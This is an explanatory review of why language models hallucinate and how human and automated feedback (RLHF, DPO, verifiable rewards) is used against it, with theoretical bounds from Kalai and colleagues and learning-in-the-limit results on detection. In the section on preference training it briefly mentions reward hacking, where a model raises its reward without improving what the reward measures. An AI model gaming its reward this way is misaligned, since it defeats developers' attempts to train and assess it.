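# Human and automated feedback for reducing hallucinations in language models

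## What hallucination is and how feedback enters training

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), choosing one, and repeating. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text and then train it further to answer questions. The trained model writes fluently on almost any subject, but it gives wrong dates and made-up dissertation titles in the same even tone as correct ones. Researchers call a plausible statement by a language model a hallucination if it is false or if the model's source text does not support it. One remedy is feedback, in which people or programs judge what a model writes and developers use the judgements to change the model.

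### Falsehoods about the world and departures from a text

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. A grader (a person or system that judges whether an output is correct) needs a fact from outside the conversation to catch this error.

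Other errors can be detected without outside facts, by comparing the model's output with the text the user provided. In an example from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a summary of a passage about playing basketball with a friend named Hill, and the model's summary calls the friend Lucas.

The names for this division vary. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucination. In older terms, from work on tasks such as translation and summarisation, an output is called intrinsic if it conflicts with the source text and extrinsic if the source cannot verify it. Zhang and colleagues add a class for answers that contradict themselves. They also count every unverifiable claim as a hallucination, but concede that many researchers disagree.

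Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that hallucination should be measured against what the model had access to, namely its training data and the user's input, rather than against the world. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Games in Paris that answer is out of date, but Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. If a user instead gives a model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place, the answer "Paris" would be a hallucination by their definition, even though the Games were in fact held there.

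The distinction matters in practice because a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when unsure, without knowing anything more, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires new information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition also shapes what a benchmark measures. The narrower definition is hard to apply because training data are hard to search, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that most advanced models' training data include Wikipedia. The wider definition is more workable for training with feedback, because a grader can compare an answer with a record or a document far more easily than with trillions of tokens of web text.

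*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), avoids these disputes by analysing an abstract set of errors. The two definitions also agree in the paper's idealised case, where the training text contains no falsehoods, because a false output cannot have support in that text.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts answers to a question with one right answer into correct answers, errors and abstentions. An abstention, such as "I don't know", may be unhelpful, but it is not an error because it makes no false claim.

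### Pretraining, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first. It adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the model gives high probability to the text in a large corpus. For a stretch of text *x* and the text *y* that follows it, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

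Here π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to *y* after *x*, and the expectation is an average over the training text. If the training text answers the question "When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" with the true date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of log 365, about 5.9, on that answer. The loss falls to about 0.7 if the model gives the true date a probability of one half, and to zero if it gives that date a probability of one.

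This formula does not include the false dates, which lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. A model that puts the other half of its probability on "I don't know" has the same loss on this text as a model that puts it on 15 June. As OpenAI explains, pretraining does not label statements as true or false and supplies only positive examples of fluent language. A false sentence in the corpus also counts as a positive example, and the loss makes the model more likely to repeat it.

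This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (all training after pretraining), Lambert (2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B gives only Bush's name and his years in office.

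Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually comes next. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model on them with the same loss, where *x* is now the question and *y* the good answer. A demonstration for the birthday question might give the true date or "I don't know". Either way, the model is trained on an example of what to write, and 15 June again does not appear in the data.

Reinforcement learning changes where the text comes from. The model writes its own answers, a grader or a formula turns each answer into a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective, which training tries to make large, as

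$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{prompts},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward *r* on the model's own answers. The second penalizes drift from the starting model π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the model's answers. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training can push the model towards strange texts on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse its output into a single high-scoring answer.

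Only the second formula, the reinforcement objective, includes the model's own mistakes, because it averages over the model's answers, while the first averages over text that somebody else wrote. If the model outputs "15 June", that answer enters the second calculation with its own score.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the starting model gives the true date 5% of the time, abstains 15% of the time and gives a false date 80% of the time. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a false date −1. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimal solution to the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.5, false dates fall to about 17%, while the true date rises to 59% and abstention to 24%. With β = 2, the penalty is stronger and false dates fall only to about 68%.

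Under the same formula, an answer that the starting model never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its reward. Reinforcement learning can shift probability among answers the model already tends to give, so if the true date is rarely among them, learning to say "I don't know" is an easier improvement. Learning this one date also doesn't help with another person's birthday. A habit of abstaining at the right moments could carry over to new questions, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

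### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The reward in the objective has to come from somewhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, obtains it from comparisons. For each prompt the fine-tuned model produces two answers, say "15 June" and "I don't know", and a human labeller picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one answer over another depends on the difference between their rewards. Writing *y_w* for the preferred answer, *y_l* for the other and σ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, the loss for one comparison is

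$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Training on many such comparisons yields a function that can score answers no labeller has read, and reinforcement learning then maximises that score.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to the birthday question would leave it unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues note that this holds for any such constant. The comparison therefore shows that "I don't know" beats "15 June", but not whether either is true. If the two answers are "3 July" and "15 June", both false, the labeller must either declare a tie, which developers typically discard, or choose on other grounds, such as wording. A labeller who has no record of the birthday is in much the same position even when one of the dates is right. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, and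 calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what developers want. Optimising heavily for a proxy risks reward hacking, in which the reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same comparisons but trains no separate reward model. They start from the best solution of the reinforcement objective, described above, and solve it backwards for the reward. This gives β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let *s*(*y*) = log π_θ(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*), the amount by which training has raised or lowered the log-probability of answer *y*. The loss is then

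$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. For the pair above, "I don't know" becomes more likely and "15 June" less likely, so the false date enters the loss directly. The answers usually come from a fixed batch that the starting model generated before training, whereas reinforcement learning samples new answers as the model changes and can penalise a false date that has only just become likely.

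When a program can check an answer, the result can serve directly as the reward. If the question asks for a date, for example, the program compares the model's answer with a stored record and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It doesn't use a reward model, and every false date scores 0 however well the model words it. But the method needs a record to check against, and someone has to decide what reward to give "I don't know". Several algorithms can use these rewards to update the model, including group-relative ones, which compare several answers to the same prompt.

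Some uses of feedback leave errors out of the training data. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers, keep those that a reward model rates highly and fine-tune on them with the ordinary supervised loss. The model learns only from these answers, so it gets no training signal from an error that the filter removes, such as "15 June".

In practice, developers combine these methods, and the mix has changed. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1 much more heavily on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and continued that stage until the model's benchmark scores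 levelled off. Companies have not published full details for the most complex recent models.

### Who gives the feedback and what it contains

"Human feedback" names the source of feedback but not its content, a distinction made in the preprint survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). Feedback may come from paid labellers, ordinary users' behaviour, another model, or a test that a program runs. Any of these could mark the answer "15 June" as wrong. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes RLAIF, a variant of RLHF in which a language model does the comparing instead of labellers; the training that follows is the same. The source mainly affects cost and reliability. People are expensive and disagree with one another, while model graders are cheap but may share biases. Programs make few mistakes, but only where there is something definite to check.

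The content of feedback determines how training can use it. Suppose a model writes, "Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist, has his birthday on 15 June."

| What the feedback contains | Example | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | "Wrong" | A reward for the whole answer |
| Better or worse | "'I don't know' is better than this" | A reward model, or DPO |
| Where the error lies | The date is wrong, the profession is right | Separate rewards for parts of the answer |
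| The correction | The same sentence with the true date | A demonstration, or a preference pair with the original |

Labelling the whole sentence "wrong" penalises the correct profession along with the false date, because a single reward covers the entire sentence. Marking only the date avoids this but takes the grader more work. Written comments such as "give no date without a source" can express still more, but developers usually have to turn them into revised answers before training on them. The survey also describes a method called KTO that trains directly on single answers marked desirable or undesirable, without pairing each one with another answer.

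Converting between these forms works better in one direction than in the other. An answer labeled "correct" and one labeled "wrong" can form a preference pair, but a preference pair doesn't show whether the preferred answer is correct. A correction contains the most information of the four, because it implies that the original was wrong, shows where, and supplies a replacement. But if developers use the corrected sentence only as a demonstration, the loss no longer includes the wrong date, 15 June, and the model trains only on a correct example.

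## Why a model fitted to correct text still makes errors

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, with the aim of low loss on new text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that achieves this aim will generate errors wherever true statements are hard to tell from false ones, even if every sentence in its corpus is true. A model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random passages from an error-free corpus, but it then gives zero probability to all other true sentences, so its loss on new text is infinite.

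### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because the writer has to judge every candidate. Kalai and colleagues formalize this by dividing the plausible strings into a set *V* of valid strings and a set *E* of errors. They assume that the training distribution *p* puts all its probability on *V*. The base model p̂ is another distribution over the same strings, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*.

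They then define a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items come from the training distribution and carry the label "valid". The other half come from *E*, with every error equally likely, and carry the label "error":

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}p(x)/2 & x\in V\\ 1/(2|E|) & x\in E.\end{cases}$$

The language model takes this test through a simple rule: a statement counts as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong verdicts. Nobody trains the model on this test, and its labels exist only in the proof. The result, for any base model, is

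$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold.

The threshold 1/|*E*| is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The proof counts the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error with a probability above the threshold adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the misclassification rate, err_iiv, and more than 1/|*E*| to the model's own error rate, err, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

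The other kind of misclassification is a valid statement at or below the threshold. Let *B* be the set of all strings at or below the threshold, whether valid or errors. The valid ones add *p*(*B*)/2 to the misclassification rate. The model assigns at least *p*(*B*) − δ of its probability to *B*. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of that can be assigned to valid statements, since there are at most |*V*| of them and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be assigned to errors. Adding the two kinds of misclassification gives the bound.

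For a birthday, *E* holds 364 wrong dates, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small. If nothing in training separates the true date from the others, the verdicts are no better than chance, err_iiv is about one half, and the bound approaches 100% unless δ is large. On a true-or-false question, |*V*|/|*E*| equals 1 and the bound is uninformative, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

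A classifier can fail because the model is inadequate, as well as because facts are missing. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "was completely out of", because the pronoun that decides it comes before those two words. On an equal mix of "she" and "he" sentences, it must err at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues place letter counting in the same class. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out first, correctly counted one. A better model can fix errors of this kind, but not errors about facts it cannot infer, such as a stranger's birthday.

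### Why training keeps δ small

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. δ measures a weak form of miscalibration at a single threshold. Let *A* be the set of statements to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|*E*|. If 60% of training text falls in *A* but 80% of the model's output does, δ is 0.2. An auditor can estimate δ by counting how many statements from each source fall in *A*, without knowing which are true. A poor model can still have a small δ. For example, a model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero.

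Pretraining pushes δ down because a gap leaves an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement in *A* by a factor *s* and rescale so that the total is one. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\log s+\log\big(s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)\big),$$

and its slope at *s* = 1 is p̂(*A*) − *p*(*A*), which is δ up to its sign. In the example the slope is 0.2, so making the model slightly less confident in those statements lowers the loss. Training stops finding such improvements only when δ is near zero.

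This holds when the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and training gets close to a local optimum. It is a good reason to expect a small δ, but it does not prove that any particular model has one. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matches its accuracy. The match is worse after reinforcement learning. The plots cover choices among four letters, and calibration over freely written statements is harder to measure.

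### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to what they call arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. Each prompt has one right answer, drawn at random from a list and independently of every other prompt, so knowing Einstein's birthday doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. The training text contains the right answer with some probability and "I don't know" otherwise.

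If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model's output cannot depend on the true date. The date might as well have been chosen after training ended, so when the model classifies possible birthdays for that person as correct or incorrect, it is right half the time on average. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, which is the probability that a new example states a fact absent from the training data.

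Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates it from the singleton rate:

$$\text{sr}=\frac{\text{number of prompts answered exactly once in training}}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of training examples. To see why this works, remove one example at random and ask whether the rest of the data still contain its fact. They do not if the fact was a singleton. The denominator counts examples rather than people. If ten statements give Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice and two people's once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although half of the four people are singletons.

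With 99% probability, any learning algorithm then satisfies

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where |*E_c*| is the number of wrong answers to prompt *c*. Kalai and colleagues summarise this in words: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The formula gives less. With 364 wrong dates the second term costs about 0.5 percentage points, and the third depends heavily on how many birthday statements the corpus holds. They also describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm and prove an upper limit on its error rate. For a singleton rate of 20% the two results come to:

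| Birthday statements in training (*N*) | Every model errs at least | The calibrated algorithm errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7% − δ | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 18.0% − δ | 20.1% |

The figures are lower at small *N* because of statistical slack in the proof, not because small corpora make models more truthful. The range narrows towards 20% as *N* grows. The δ remains at every size, so "at least 20%" describes a perfectly calibrated model trained on a very large corpus.

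The calibrated algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the corpus does not solve the problem. It repeats the dates it has seen. For a person it has not seen, it answers "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. If 10% of the text's answers to such questions are "I don't know", the algorithm guesses on the other 90%. The *Nature* version of the work also states that removing errors from the corpus and including abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations.

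### The earlier theorem and what it leaves unexplained

The link between singletons and hallucination comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They considered a model that writes without a prompt and never abstains, and facts of the kind "who ate what, when, where and why", such as a named person's tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Their simplest bound, again with 99% probability, is

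$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term is the singleton rate, which they call the "monofact" rate, and *n* is the number of training documents. They assume that, after training, all statements the model has not seen are equally likely to be true.

The 2025 theorem extends the earlier result to prompts, abstentions and cases with fewer possible wrong answers. For birthdays, the third term of the earlier bound would be 300/364, or 82%, which exceeds a monofact rate of 20% and makes the bound uninformative. The corresponding term in the 2025 theorem is only 2/364. The earlier bound is informative for lunches, because the number of false combinations of person, food, place and date is enormous. If half of all posts about lunch appear once, a calibrated model should invent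 about half of the lunches it reports.

Kalai and Vempala note that their argument gives no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times in its training data, or on arithmetic, where it can learn the rule. References to published articles are usually repeated too, since even an uncited paper tends to appear in indexes and on its authors' web pages. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations when Kalai and Vempala wrote, and lawyers had paid a $5,000 fine over made-up cases. These errors must have a cause other than missing facts, and the paper suggests limited model capacity as one possibility.

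### Experiments on repetition and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlled how often each fact occurred to test how hallucination varies with the singleton rate and with calibration. They began with bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, and trained them on film facts of six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows a rate of 50% when every fact is a singleton because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. Some of the errors also came from the models' use of only the preceding item, since versions that used more of the earlier items hallucinated less on similar data.

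They then fine-tuned four small transformers on synthetic biographies whose singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. To test calibration separately, they held the rate at 27.65% and deliberately made T5-Small overconfident by repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% without the use of any labelled errors.

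The improvement is narrower than that figure suggests. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the model wrote freely, and they explain the result by arguing that repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned with high confidence. The model can then lower its error rate by returning to familiar biographies more often. When they prompted it for particular facts, its error rate stayed near the level before the repetition, whereas the error rate under ordinary training kept slowly falling. They warn that a model trained with repetition may bring up the repeated facts too readily.

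The effect also depended on the architecture. In two GPT-2 models, whose decoder-only design is closer to that of today's chat models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages did little in any model. These experiments reasonably support the general relationship, but the 40% reduction comes from one small model. Miao and Kearns did not strictly test the inequality itself, because the size of each effect varied too much between models. Kalai and Vempala were the reviewers of their paper. No experiment of this kind has yet measured singleton rates and free-form hallucination together in a frontier model's pretraining.

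### Errors from limited memory

A model might avoid all the errors above by rejecting any arbitrary fact that it did not see in training. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that even this takes a lot of memory. The paper assumes a closed world, in which training covers every fact and anything else counts as false. This leaves no missing mass, so the singleton argument does not apply. The model only has to recognise *n* true statements within a vastly larger set of plausible ones, using a limited number of bits.

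Computer scientists know a similar problem from the Bloom filter, a compact data structure that recognises every item on a list but also accepts some items that are not on it. A simplified picture is a store that keeps a short fingerprint of each fact. A false statement whose fingerprint happens to match gets through. Guo and Li prove that, when cross-entropy loss scores the model's confidence and facts are rare among plausible statements, the best use of memory has exactly this shape. The model gives all facts the same high confidence. It gives most false statements a confidence of zero, but it gives a share *q* of them the same high confidence as the facts. The memory this takes is

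$$\log_2(1/q)\ \text{bits per fact}.$$

With ten bits per fact, a model accepts one false statement in 1,024, and each further bit halves that share. But if false statements outnumber facts by a million to one, a model with ten bits per fact still accepts almost a thousand false statements for every fact.

A stricter cut-off doesn't help at this optimum, because the accepted falsehoods have the same score as the facts. Guo and Li show that any yes-or-no rule based on scores can accept fewer falsehoods only by using more memory or rejecting more facts. In their limit, where the number of possible statements grows without end, a model that accepted no falsehoods would need unlimited memory unless it rejected everything.

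Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. They trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Many non-facts received scores near zero, as the theory predicts, and a visible group received the same high scores as the facts. In the model with one parameter per fact, the stored information was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 identification numbers, either invented or taken from real books. Its stored information was 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between stored information and error rates.

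Guo and Li trained these models on random non-facts labelled "false" as well as on facts, so training on labelled errors does not remove the memory limit. It does affect which mistakes the model makes. When the loss gave more weight to recognising facts, the models accepted many more falsehoods, so Guo and Li advise putting more emphasis on rejecting non-facts. However, the experiments tested models on judging single random strings, and language has patterns that a model can use to save memory. Where facts have no pattern, an external database can get round the limit because the model no longer has to store them in its parameters.

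### How far the argument reaches

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It looks up the answers to recorded questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", works out sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. If the records are correct, it never hallucinates. The theorem still holds, but δ is large because the system abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text. Pretraining would penalise these abstentions, but a user who wants reliable answers to a fixed set of questions would not mind them.

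The bound therefore applies most strongly to calibrated base models, since post-training can reduce calibration. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that persists after post-training to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. The statistical argument also does not apply equally to all errors. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a summary must depart from its source, since a system that can compare the two could filter out the mistakes. The 2025 theorem treats a long answer with any mistake as a single error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten.

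Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to the setting of Kalai and Vempala and trace unavoidable hallucination to a simpler property that they call innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large enough, but a badly calibrated model may innovate too, and in either case it hallucinates with high probability. The database system avoids hallucination because its factual answers come from its records. Its calculator produces new statements, but they follow a rule, and the framework covers only facts that follow no rule.

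Das and Srivastava also show that more data cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound left open the possibility that enough data would do so, because under its weakest assumptions the bound weakens as the corpus grows. The new bounds do not weaken as the corpus grows. Researchers studying learning in the limit ask a related question, whether errors eventually stop as correct examples accumulate.

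This result depends on an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava note that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, whatever its meaning. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it was true. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, so a model has no clues for telling which ones are. Real text often contains such clues. For example, someone who has read about a person's school years can rule out most birth years, though not most birthdays.

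## Proofs that labelled errors make hallucination detection possible

The bounds so far concern a model trained on a given amount of text. Learning in the limit, a branch of learning theory that dates from the 1960s, studies whether a learner that receives examples forever eventually stops making mistakes. The learner has unlimited data and computing time, so if it still fails, the examples must lack the information it needs. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use this approach to study a detector, an algorithm that must decide whether a language model hallucinates. They prove that correct examples alone are usually not enough for detection, and that labelled errors make it possible.

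### Identifying a language from examples

E. Mark Gold introduced the framework in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), partly to study how children learn to speak. A language here is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages *L*₁, *L*₂, and so on, one of which is the target *K*. At each step it receives another example and names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some step on, it always names *K*. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that step, and Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles note in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (2007) that in general no algorithm can.

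Gold considered two ways of presenting examples. A "text" lists every string in the target and no others, in any order and with any repetitions. An "informant" lists every possible string, each labelled as belonging to the target or not, so it includes errors as well as correct examples.

With an informant, a simple method works for any list of candidates whose strings the learner can check. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Every candidate listed before *K* differs from *K* on at least one string, and the label of that string eventually rules the candidate out.

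With a text, the same method can get stuck on a candidate that is too large. If a candidate contains all of *K* and some further strings, no example from *K* can contradict it. Gold proved that no learner can identify from text any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Even the regular languages, which are among the simplest classes in formal language theory, therefore cannot be identified this way.

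In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a text is enough. Each candidate *L_i* must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings *T_i* ⊆ *L_i* such that

$$\text{if } T_i\subseteq L_j,\ \text{then } L_j \text{ is not a proper subset of } L_i .$$

Once the learner has seen all of *T_i*, it can safely guess *L_i* as long as every example fits. If the target is some other language that also contains *T_i*, it is not a proper subset of *L_i*, so it must have a string outside *L_i*. When this string appears, the learner can drop its guess.

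Suppose that the strings are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that *L_i* contains all multiples of *i*. The single number *i* is then a tell-tale for *L_i*, because any candidate that contains *i* also contains all its multiples. The learner only has to compute the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the target is the multiples of 6 and the text begins 18, 30, 12, the greatest common divisor is 18 after one number and 6 from then on. Another order could delay this, but the learner is right by the time 6 appears. Lange and colleagues also describe a more general condition from Angluin's work, under which a text is enough whenever each string belongs to only finitely many candidates. The multiples meet this condition because a number belongs to *L_i* only if *i* divides it, and every number has finitely many divisors.

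A small change to the candidates can leave one of them without a tell-tale. Suppose the candidates are the set of all numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one number. A tell-tale for the set of all numbers would have to be finite, so some number *n* would lie outside it. The set of all numbers except *n* would then contain the tell-tale and be a proper subset of the set of all numbers, which Angluin's condition rules out. For hallucination, each number could stand for a reference, and the target for the references that exist. A list of real papers, however long it grows, doesn't show that any other paper does not exist.

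### Generating is easier than identifying

A language model only has to write true statements, not identify the set of all of them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The learner again receives a text of an unknown target, but now it must output strings it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to the target. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, where "countable" means that the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

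The generator favours small candidates. At each step, it discards the candidates that conflict with the examples, then looks for candidates that lie inside every surviving candidate before them on the list. The target eventually has this property, because any earlier candidate that does not contain the whole target eventually conflicts with an example. From then on, any candidate further down the list with this property lies inside the target. The generator chooses the last such candidate among the first *t* on the list, with *t* growing at every step, and writes an unseen string from it. It may never identify the target, but it eventually writes only true strings.

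An even simpler rule works for the collection made up of the set of all numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one number. It always outputs the second-smallest number that has not yet appeared. If the target leaves out 7, the numbers 1 to 6 all appear eventually, and from then on 7 is the smallest missing number, so the rule never outputs it. If the target contains every number, any output is true.

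This result is consistent with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues about models fitted to correct text, because the two tasks differ. Their theorem concerns a model that has seen finitely many examples and imitates how often statements occur in them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may make any finite number of errors before it stops making them. It also need not reproduce the training distribution, and may leave out much of what is true. If it has to cover the target broadly, the task becomes harder, and in some versions as hard as identification.

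So correct examples can be enough for a generator that limits itself to safe statements, but a detector has to judge whatever the model outputs.

### The detection game

Karbasi and colleagues describe detection as a game between a detector and an adversary, an imaginary opponent that arranges the worst case. The elements of the game correspond roughly to parts of a real system:

| Element | In the game | Interpretation |
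|---|---|---|
| Domain | A countable set of strings | All statements a model could write |
| Candidates | *L*₁, *L*₂, … | Possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements |
| Target *K* | One candidate, unknown to the detector | What is actually true |
| Text | Every string in *K*, one at a time | A training corpus without errors |
| Set *G* | Any set of strings | Everything the language model outputs |

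The adversary chooses the target, the order of the text and the set *G*. At every step *t* the detector sees one more true statement. It may also ask finitely many questions of the form "does the model output this string?" and receives correct answers. It then outputs a verdict *d_t*, which is 1 for "does not hallucinate" and 0 for "hallucinates". The detector succeeds if there is a step *t*\* such that, for all *t* > *t*\*,

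$$d_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G\subseteq K\\ 0 & \text{if } G\not\subseteq K.\end{cases}$$

A collection allows detection in the limit if a single detector succeeds for every target in the collection, every order of the text and every set *G*.

The verdict covers the model as a whole, so a single false statement in its output makes "hallucinates" the right answer. The set *G* is also an idealisation, because under ordinary sampling a language model gives every string a nonzero probability, and *G* would contain every string. To apply the definition, one would have to count only strings above some probability, much as Kalai and colleagues use a threshold in their proof.

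The game leaves out prompts, errors in the training text and statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. It also sets no limit on computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen their negative result, since a task that is impossible with clean data and unlimited computation remains impossible with noisy data and less computation.

### Detection is as hard as identification

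Their main theorem is that hallucinations can be detected from correct examples alone, for a countable collection of languages, if and only if a learner can identify the languages in that collection from text. By Angluin's result, detection is therefore possible only if every language in the collection has a tell-tale. The proof shows how to turn a detection algorithm into an identification algorithm, and vice versa.

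Suppose first that an identification algorithm exists. The detector passes each example to this algorithm and uses the candidate it returns as the current guess about which strings are true. At step *t*, the detector checks which of the first *t* strings of the domain the model outputs. It reports "hallucinates" if any of these is outside the current guess, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

After some step, the guess is always *K*. If the model outputs only true statements, the detector then finds nothing outside the guess, so its verdict stays right. If the model outputs a false statement, that statement has some position in the domain, say the thousandth. The detector finds it at every step from step 1,000 on, or from the step at which the guess settles on *K* if that comes later.

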